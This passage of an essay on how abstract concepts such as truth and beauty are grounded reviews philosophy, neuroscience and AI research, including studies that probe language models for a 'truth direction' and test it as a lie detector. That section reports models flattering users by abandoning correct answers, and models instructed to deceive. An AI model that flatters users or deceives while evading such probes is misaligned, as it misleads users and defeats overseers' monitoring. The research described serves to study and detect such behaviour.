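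For general claims, Barsalou says the simulation has to match in every relevant situation. He arrived at this after Stellan Ohlsson objected that astronomers' failure to find messages from aliens doesn't make it false that there are aliens. Barsalou agreed that one failed match is not enough and that people have to examine many situations before they call such a claim false. But nobody can examine every situation. People understand "All ravens are black" to mean more than any series of matches they have experienced, and Barsalou's account relies on the word "every" to cover the difference.

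Mathematics is the hardest case for sensory grounding. The angles of a flat figure with 1,000 straight sides add up to 998 × 180 degrees, but nobody can picture such a figure well enough to distinguish it from one with 999. Adams and Campbell gave the thousand-sided figure as an example of a concept with no perceptual content. Barsalou's reply to such cases was to find the situations in which people use the concept and look for the experiences that matter in them. For the scientific sense of truth, these experiences include forming a hypothesis and testing it against data. In mathematics, they would presumably include following a proof. This can feel like things falling into place, but people have had the same feeling about proofs that later turned out to contain a mistake.

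Wiemer-Hastings and Graesser (1999), in *Perceiving abstract concepts*, add that Barsalou's theory makes no clearly testable predictions about what people simulate for a particular abstract concept. Barsalou had preliminary support from a pilot study in which people mentioned more events and inner states for "truth" than for concrete words, as they did in his later property lists. This fits his theory, but it also fits the view that people learn what "truth" means from talk and then think of occasions when somebody told the truth.

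Frege had rejected the idea that truth is a kind of match. He argued that to find out whether a picture matches reality, one would have to find out whether it is *true* that it matches, and so on without end. Barsalou can resist this argument because, on his account, the match is an event in the brain that can succeed without anyone judging that it has, just as a key can fit a lock. If he is right, it makes sense to look for truth inside whatever is doing the thinking.

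### Computing a truth direction

Researchers have done this with language models. They feed a model true and false statements and, in the simplest method, compute a direction as for valence, by subtracting one mean activation from the other:

*θ* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false)

The method gives a new statement with activation *h* the score *θ · (h − m)*, where *m* is the midpoint between the two means. It classifies the statement as true if the score is positive.

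A two-dimensional example shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the first four statements in the table are the training examples. The mean of the true ones is (1, 2) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, −2), so *θ* = (2, 4) and the midpoint is (0, 0). The score of "Rome is in Italy" is 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6.

| Statement | Truth value | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
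|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | 14 | 2 |
| Rome is in Italy | true | (1, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −3) | −14 | −2 |
| Rome is in Peru | false | (−1, −1) | −6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −3) | −10 | 2 |
| Rome is not in Peru | true | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 3) | 10 | −2 |
| Rome is not in Italy | false | (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 |

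The direction (2, 4) classifies all four training statements correctly and all four negated ones incorrectly, because a statement's second coordinate doesn't depend on the word "not". It is positive whenever the city and the country match, which makes the training statements true but the negated ones false. If the researchers recompute the means from all eight statements, the second coordinate cancels out, and the new direction, (2, 0), classifies every statement correctly.

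Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) used this difference of means, which they called mass-mean probing, along with other kinds of probe. They concluded, from causal as well as correlational evidence, that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction. The directions they found also carried over to other topics and sentence structures. In 2024, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that an earlier kind of truth classifier failed on negated statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such failures the same year. They found one direction that separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not", and another that reverses for negated sentences. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" picks up a mixture of the two.

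In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced both directions through the 32 layers of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured success by the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other sentences of that kind. But between layers 4 and 10, it scored about 0 on the negated versions. By the middle layers, it worked well on both.

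The balance between the two directions changes over the same layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variation connected with truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues examined, each accounts for about a third, and in later layers the general direction has the larger share. So the model's early layers apparently represent that Paris and France go together, and only its later layers represent what the whole sentence claims about them.

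### Whether the direction carries over

A direction for truth should work for any subject. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used statements that are true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical and unethical conduct. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four, even though the kinds have little in common. But another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements, so the false ones may share a quirk of style unrelated to truth.

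Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalize less well when a statement takes several steps to check. They used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these claims scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with one operation also did much worse on equations with two, and probes trained on two operations scored less than 0.65 on three.

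The direction's failure on statements about counting doesn't show that truth about counting is a different thing for the model from truth about cities. If the direction reflects what the model has worked out, it should fail where the model has worked out nothing. A model with 8 billion weights that has to finish counting by the time it reaches the final full stop may often not know how many of the cities are German. Poulis and colleagues cite the 0.82 as evidence that it can do the task, but they didn't check its answers. They also tested no model with more than 9 billion weights and none that reasons step by step before it answers.

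The direction that best separates true from false statements also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the best direction without the question. At some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse when it was added. But the question also helped probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false statements about cities perfectly with the question, and scored 0.96 without it.

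However, the angle between two directions can be misleading. Ying and colleagues found that the usual measure of this angle explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. Activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in those dimensions and still give nearly the same answers. When the researchers weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it, the measure explained 98%.

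They also found two cases in which probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, little better than guessing. In the first, flattery, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements here, so the researchers counted *true* statements as lies.

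A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, including these two. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of statement doesn't find it. But they acknowledge that a direction fitted to many datasets might be a sum of several narrower ones rather than something all the datasets share. They also warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception, as one would expect if its direction were a sum.

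### Truth, common opinion or the model's own view

Even a direction that separated true from false statements in every dataset might not represent truth. Most of the true statements that researchers use are also ones that people commonly make and that the model treats as true. A high score for "Paris is in France" could therefore mean that the statement is true, that people often say it, or that the model treats it as true.

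One possible origin of truth directions fits both the first and the second explanation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on texts that each contain two factual claims. In some texts both claims are true, and in the others both are random. Suppose half the texts are accurate and each claim has 100 possible answers. A model that ignores the first claim should give the correct answer to the second a probability of 50.5%. A model that takes into account whether the first claim is true should give that answer a probability of about 99% if it is and 1% if it isn't.

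A model therefore predicts the next word better if it tracks whether a text has been accurate so far, and the tiny model developed a truth direction that adjusts its confidence accordingly. But in this setup, the right answer is the one the reliable texts give. If reliable-looking texts all repeated the same myth, a direction that arose like this would presumably score the myth as true.

Other experiments suggest that context also affects probe results. According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that putting a premise before a statement can change how a probe scores it. Ying and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which a model was instructed to deceive, and probes matched the answer it had been told to give instead of the facts.

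In the experiment with the dishonest speaker, the labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked what the speaker was supposed to say would have scored close to 1. The score was near 0.55, which fits neither. Probes trained on the dishonest speaker scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so literal truth seems to play some part.

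The flattery result has two possible explanations. The model may represent the user's statement as false and agree anyway, in which case the probe has missed a lie. Or the user's claim to a doctorate may have led the model to represent the statement as true, as it might persuade a person, in which case there was no lie. In the 70-billion-weight model, post-training lowered the flattery score of probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements from 0.74 to 0.62.

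Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection, in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), applies to all these methods. The probe may have picked up something merely correlated with truth, such as being widely believed. Checking that a statement and its negation get opposite scores doesn't help much, because if most people believe a statement, most people also reject its negation. In a companion paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the two philosophers set out four conditions for counting an internal state as something like a belief:

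- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, for example by not accepting both a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Truth directions are accurate for simple facts, and from the middle layers onwards they handle negation coherently. They are largely but not completely uniform. The evidence that models use them is the weakest. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B while it chose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction may be useful for monitoring a model even if the model makes little use of it.

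An experiment with an invented town could separate the candidates better. Researchers would train a model on texts about the town, most of which assert that the bridge is open. A few texts, by engineers whose other reports always prove accurate, state that it is closed, and it is. All the texts, including the engineers', wrongly assert that the ferry runs on Sundays. The researchers then ask the model to plan deliveries, to see which statements it relies on. Suppose it avoids the bridge and books the Sunday ferry:

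| Statement | True in the town | Asserted by most texts | Relied on by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | no | yes | no |
| The ferry runs on Sundays | no | yes | yes |

The researchers would score both statements with a direction computed from ordinary facts about cities. If both score high, the direction probably tracks what most texts assert. If only the ferry statement scores high, the direction tracks the model's own view. Two low scores would suggest that it tracks truth itself. But nothing in the texts reveals the ferry mistake, so the model could get that statement right only by luck, as could a person whose evidence was all misleading.

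The researchers could also test the influence of context by having a character in a story declare that the bridge is open, then checking whether the score rises while the model still avoids the bridge in its own plans. To test whether the model uses the direction, they could raise the score artificially and ask for a new delivery route. If the model then sends the van across the bridge, it is using the direction to decide what to treat as true.

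## Beauty, and what computer models predict about it

Beauty resists sensory grounding, even though it looks like the easiest of Harnad's three examples to ground. Harnad makes an exception for beauty, suggesting that we learn it more from our own senses than from critics. We can find out whether a bridge is open by asking someone, but we have to listen to a melody to know whether it is beautiful. Yet the shape of a beautiful face and the pitches of a beautiful melody have no obvious sensory feature in common, and mathematicians find beauty in proofs that look much like clumsy ones on the page.

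### Two senses with nothing in common

In Plato's dialogue *Hippias Major*, Socrates asks the travelling teacher Hippias what makes beautiful things beautiful. (The Greek word, *kalon*, also means "fine" and applies to laws and conduct.) Hippias first says that a beautiful girl is beautiful. Socrates answers that a horse, a lyre and a pot can be beautiful too, and that the girl would look ugly next to a goddess. Hippias then proposes gold. Socrates objects that the sculptor Phidias gave his Athena an ivory face, and that a fig-wood spoon suits a pot of soup better than a golden one.

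The last of Socrates' own proposals is that beauty is what pleases us through sight or hearing. He then asks why these two senses should count when the pleasures of food and sex don't. Pleasing one particular sense can't be what makes things beautiful, since beautiful melodies don't please the eye and beautiful statues don't please the ear. The two pleasures must share something that the others lack, but the only common feature the two men find fails because of an objection Socrates has already raised.

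The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave a more general reason for such failures in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). He argued that no list of features visible to anyone with normal eyesight can guarantee that a thing is delicate, graceful or garish. A critic may call a vase delicate because of its pale colours and slender curves, but another pale, slender vase may just be insipid. Such features can only rule a term out. For example, a painting done entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. By contrast, four equal sides and four right angles guarantee that a figure is square, and even a person with no taste can check for them.

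Sibley's claim resembles McDowell's claim about cruelty, with taste in place of moral concern. But Sibley's claim is about what follows from the meaning of a word. It could be true even if nearly all the landscapes people find beautiful had some measurable feature in common, as long as nobody could have worked this out from the word "beautiful".

### Defining beauty by the response to it

Perhaps beautiful things are alike in their effect on people. Poisons are alike in this way, since arsenic and a toadstool have little in common except that both harm anyone who swallows them.

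David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic discussion of this idea. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models rate faces, takes its motto from the essay: "Beauty is no quality in things themselves". Hume attributes that sentence to a sceptical philosophy that he only half accepts. He agrees that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object, but adds that nature has fitted certain qualities in objects to produce the feeling. He also says that anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as wrong as someone who thinks a molehill is as high as a mountain.

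As a definition, the idea is roughly this:

*x* is beautiful if and only if *x* tends to produce response *R* in people *P* under conditions *C*

Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. Because the definition includes the word "tends", a flower that nobody has seen can be beautiful, just as a toadstool that nobody has eaten can be poisonous.

One objection is that the definition is circular if *R* is the experience of finding something beautiful, because it then uses the word it is supposed to explain. Describing *R* as pleasure in looking or listening avoids the circularity but is too broad, because a good joke gives pleasure without being beautiful. Circularity would make a dictionary entry useless, but it is less of a problem for an account of how people learn the word, because a child who has the response doesn't need a description of it. She can notice that a sunset and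 a lullaby affect her in a similar way, and hear adults call both beautiful.

The other objection is that people can respond wrongly. A tired concertgoer may feel nothing during a beautiful slow movement, and a proud father may be enchanted by his child's terrible recital. The definition handles these cases by counting only the responses of suitable people in suitable conditions. For Hume, the suitable people are critics with good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in comparing works and no prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

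The key shows that both men could taste what was in the wine, but it doesn't show that leather makes wine worse. So we can check a critic's perception independently, but not her preferences. If we pick critics because they prefer the truly beautiful works, the definition is circular again.

Hume also accepted that good critics can differ without either being at fault. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Societies differ too. Grandas and colleagues contrast Americans, who admire straight, square teeth, with the Aka of central Africa, who commonly shave theirs to points. One Aka woman compared people with unsharpened teeth to chimpanzees. Whether a smile is beautiful therefore depends on which group *P* is.

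That result is easier to accept for teeth than for Ana and Ben's dispute about raising animals for food, since an American and an Aka can both be right about whose smile appeals to them. It is harder to accept for Milton and Ogilby. A philosopher could keep Hume's verdict on the two poets by saying that a beautiful thing *merits* the response, whether or not people have it. But then there must be facts about what merits admiration, and these are no easier to detect than beauty.

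### Looking for the response in the brain

Brain scans offer a way to identify *R* without using the word "beautiful". The English critic Clive Bell asked what quality Persian bowls, Giotto's frescoes and the windows at Chartres had in common. Ishizu and Zeki (2011), in *Toward A Brain-Based Theory of Beauty*, started from his question but asked instead what people's experiences of beautiful things had in common.

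They scanned 21 volunteers from Europe, America, Japan, China and India, only one of whom was an artist or musician. In the scanner, each volunteer saw 30 paintings and heard 30 musical excerpts for 16 seconds each, and classified every one as beautiful, indifferent or ugly. They then compared brain activity during the beautiful items with activity during the ugly ones. Only one area of the cortex was more active for beauty in both paintings and music. It was part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, and its activity rose with the beauty rating. The researchers found no area that was more active for ugliness in both.

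Ishizu and Zeki tentatively proposed that all works that appear beautiful to someone have one thing in common, which is that activity in this area changes when the person experiences them. *Clive Bell's "Significant Form" and the neurobiology of aesthetics* reports that experiencing mathematical beauty also activates the area, which matters because a proof has no characteristic look or sound.

The proposal avoids the circularity, but it also means that no response can be wrong. The researchers accept this, since their definition covers only what one person experiences as beautiful at one moment. Another problem is that they found the brain area by asking people what was beautiful. If a song moved someone to tears but the area showed no activity, we would sooner doubt the theory than the listener.

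The most common objection is that the area responds to reward in general. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) scanned six people while each rated 1,000 paintings. In all six, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with this area, tracked how much they liked a painting. The paper also cites earlier work in which the same part of the brain tracked the pleasantness of tastes and smells. Ishizu and Zeki knew of a study in which juice and money activated their area, but they thought its statistics were weak, partly because it restricted its search to a small part of the brain. Their own test for an overlap between painting and music also relied on a restricted search.

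Their better reply was to define an experience of beauty as activity in the reward area together with activity in the visual or auditory cortex. This is close to Socrates' last proposal, that beauty is pleasure through sight or hearing, and it has the same problem. Drinking juice activates areas for taste, so the theory needs a reason why delicious juice isn't beautiful.

*Seeking the "Beauty Center" in the Brain* (2020), a meta-analysis of 49 brain-scanning studies by Hu Chuan-Peng and colleagues, also weakens the case for a single beauty area. Beautiful faces consistently activated one region and beautiful visual art another, and the researchers found no region common to both. A meta-analysis can miss a small shared area, so the result doesn't refute Ishizu and Zeki. But the common response they reported for painting and music may not extend to every kind of beauty, and where it does, it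 may reflect pleasure in general rather than beauty specifically.

### Predicting taste from thirteen features

Other researchers have gone back to the objects. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, had 1,359 people online rate about 60 paintings each, and seven people in the laboratory rate all 1,001. They described each painting by 13 features. Nine were measurements such as contrast in hue, blurring and the size of the largest segment. People with experience of art judged the other four, such as how abstract or concrete a painting was. The model then predicted how much someone would like a painting from a weighted sum:

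predicted liking = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₃*f*₁₃

Here *f*₁ to *f*₁₃ are the painting's features and *w*₁ to *w*₁₃ are weights fitted to people's ratings. Weights fitted to one group's ratings predicted other people's ratings well above chance. With the measured features alone, weights fitted to ratings of paintings also predicted ratings of photographs, and vice versa, although different people had rated the two sets. So some of what people like in pictures depends on fairly simple visual properties.

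But the same feature can make one person like a picture more and another like it less. When the researchers fitted weights to each online participant, 78% fell into a group that apparently preferred scenery and impressionism. Concreteness had a large negative weight for another 15%, who preferred abstract art, and the remaining 7% liked dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the method doesn't explain some of each person's preferences, which may depend on a painting's meaning or on the person's past.

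The ratings also measured liking rather than beauty. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments (2026)* distinguishes the two because people may like artworks that they don't find beautiful. Ishizu and Zeki give Francis Bacon's paintings as an example of art that has great merit but may not strike a viewer as beautiful.

### Image models without feelings

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, did ask about beauty, and used 180 image models instead of hand-picked features. Most of these models had learned to recognise objects or to tell images apart, and none had learned to judge beauty. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of each model's activations to people's average ratings of the pictures, always testing it on a picture left out of the fitting. The table compares the average object-recognition model with a typical person. For the person,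 the researchers correlated their ratings with the average of everyone else's.

| Pictures rated for beauty | Typical person | Average model |
|---|---|---|
| 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| artworks, buildings, faces and landscapes | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| only the artworks from the second set | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The researchers fitted each model to the average rating, whereas a person answers according to her own taste, so the results don't mean the models have better taste than people. When the researchers fitted the models to individuals instead, the correlation for beauty averaged 0.43, ranging from 0.67 for the most predictable person to −0.08 for the least. People with unusual tastes were harder to predict.

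To find out how much of the predictable variation a model captured, the researchers also estimated the highest correlation that any model could reach. They did this by checking how well average ratings from half the people matched those from the other half. For the 900 photographs the ceiling was 0.989, so the average model explained

(0.746 / 0.989)² ≈ 0.57

or 57% of the variation that it could have explained. Across ratings of beauty, pleasantness and arousal, the best model trained only on images explained 73%. The best version of CLIP, which also learned from captions, explained 87%. The extra may not come from understanding language. CLIP learned from far more images, and some of its captions probably called pictures beautiful. In a fairer comparison of models trained on the same images, learning from captions instead of images alone added less than five percentage points, and for one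 of three model sizes it added nothing.

Models with random weights predicted much worse than trained models. The later layers of trained models, which respond more to whole objects and scenes than to edges and colours, generally predicted best. Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception contributes more to the feeling of beauty than many theories allow. The result does show that much of what moves people in a picture is in the picture itself. But predicting a feeling doesn't show what the feeling consists of. A thermometer can predict when people will complain of the heat, but discomfort is not mostly a matter of measuring temperature. The models also had to learn from people's ratings before they could predict any. In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, Zhang and Kreiman make the same point about a study of paintings by Iigaya and colleagues.

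### How much taste people share

A model of average taste can predict only the tastes people share. Two studies cited by Grandas and colleagues attribute about 60% of the variation in ratings of faces to shared taste and 40% to individual taste. *The shape of individual differences in judgment (2026)* reports less agreement about art. When more than 500 people rated 11,723 artworks, 62% of the variation in ratings was not shared, compared with 46% for a collection of photographs.

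Some of that variation reflects stable differences in people's taste in art. The researchers split the artworks into halves and measured how much each person preferred abstract to figurative art in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.96. The pattern also appears in film. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, simple visual features predicted from moment to moment how beautiful viewers found two films. Predictions carried over less well from one viewer to another for *Loving Vincent*, which is made of paintings, than for *Home*.

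The strongest evidence for shared features comes from faces and natural scenes, and the weakest from art, which people make partly to differ from earlier work. The response-based definition fits this pattern well. If nearly everyone responds to a valley in the same way, who belongs to *P* hardly matters there, though it matters a lot for an abstract painting.

### Chatbots as judges

Researchers can also ask a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, how beautiful something is. Grandas and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The models ranked the faces much as people did, but their scores were higher and closer together. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback has made models less likely to give low scores. All of the researchers have financial ties to a company that sells beauty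 advice, although it would not obviously benefit from the finding that chatbots give higher scores than people do.

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, also found that models gave higher ratings than people did, using 347 images of many kinds. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they counted among the leading models as of June 2025. The models' average rating was about 0.97*x* + 1.36, where *x* is people's average rating on a nine-point scale. The models therefore agreed closely with people about which images were more beautiful, but rated everything more than a point higher. Even so, a person's rating was closer on average to a model's than to another person's, as one would expect if the models' ratings stay close to the average.

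The researchers then asked which bodily sensations and emotions went with beauty. In people, higher beauty ratings went with stronger sensations in the upper abdomen and in no other part of the body. Most of the models' answers showed no such link. The models tended to report weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful images, which people did not. The models mostly connected beauty with the same emotions as people did, such as joy and admiration, but they also connected it with awe, which people didn't. People write much more about the joy of a beautiful view than about feeling it in their stomachs, so a model that learned about beauty from text could easily get the emotions right and the bodily sensations wrong.

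If beauty is a matter of response, language models have more access to people's verdicts than to the response itself. They can still predict an individual's taste. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews (2026)*, a system interviewed people about what they liked and then predicted their ratings of images better than other people could. It had more difficulty with preferences that people couldn't put into words.

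Models do much worse when the choice is between similar images. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image? (2025)*, GPT-4o's agreement with people about the aesthetics of AI-generated images was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *TASTE (2026)* asked models which of two AI-generated designs professional designers preferred. Models changed some verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the designs. On the rest, they agreed with the majority of five designers 55% to 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

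These results don't necessarily conflict with the good ones. Nearly everyone notices the large differences in a collection that runs from sunsets to rubbish heaps, but people disagree more about differences in spacing and balance between two posters made from the same brief. Much of the models' success may therefore come from learning which kinds of thing people find beautiful. *A neural signature for the perceived beauty of visual categories*, which collected beauty ratings for 634 kinds of object, notes that people like butterflies and roses more than maggots and potatoes. Recognising that a picture shows a maggot is enough to predict a low rating.

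### From landscapes to faces to melodies

The vanishing intersections argument depends on the premise that beautiful things share no sensory feature, which is doubtful for beautiful faces. Grandas and colleagues list averageness, symmetry and signs of health and youth among the features that psychologists broadly agree on, and Conwell and colleagues' models predicted average ratings of faces with a correlation of 0.88. People also notice facial beauty very quickly, much as they notice colour or size. In *SSPP 2025*, a blog post on the perception of beauty, Guter (2025) warns that this sensitivity doesn't prove that we see beauty itself, because we may be perceiving something else that goes with it. But a learner could still use that other feature to sort faces, as long as it reliably goes with beauty.

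The premise looks better once we compare different kinds of thing. Conwell and colleagues fitted their models to the beauty ratings of one kind of picture and tested them on others:

| Fitted to | Tested on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| landscapes in the first set | landscapes in the second set | 0.45 |
| landscapes in the second set | landscapes in the first set | 0.47 |
| landscapes in the second set | all kinds of picture in the first set | 0.31 |
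| faces in the second set | all kinds of picture in the first set | 0.06 |

What the models learned about beautiful landscapes carried over to new landscapes and partly to other pictures, but what they learned about beautiful faces was almost useless elsewhere. This is unsurprising if symmetry and youth are what matter in a face, since those qualities don't apply to most landscapes.

The failure is not conclusive. Photographs of faces differ from one another in only a few ways, so a model fitted to them can't learn what makes a lake beautiful, even if some feature contributes to the beauty of both. Models fitted to many kinds of picture at once do well on all of them, but they could be recognising the kind of picture and applying a separate rule for each, just as a general truth direction might be a sum of narrower ones. A better test would be to fit a model to every kind of picture except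 faces and then see whether it could rank faces by beauty.

No such test could find a visual feature shared with a melody or a proof. A child might learn from examples which landscapes people call beautiful and still not know from them which music people would call beautiful. If the first melody she loves affects her as the lake did, she can call it beautiful without being told. She has then used something the lake and the melody have in common that neither her eyes nor her ears could have detected.
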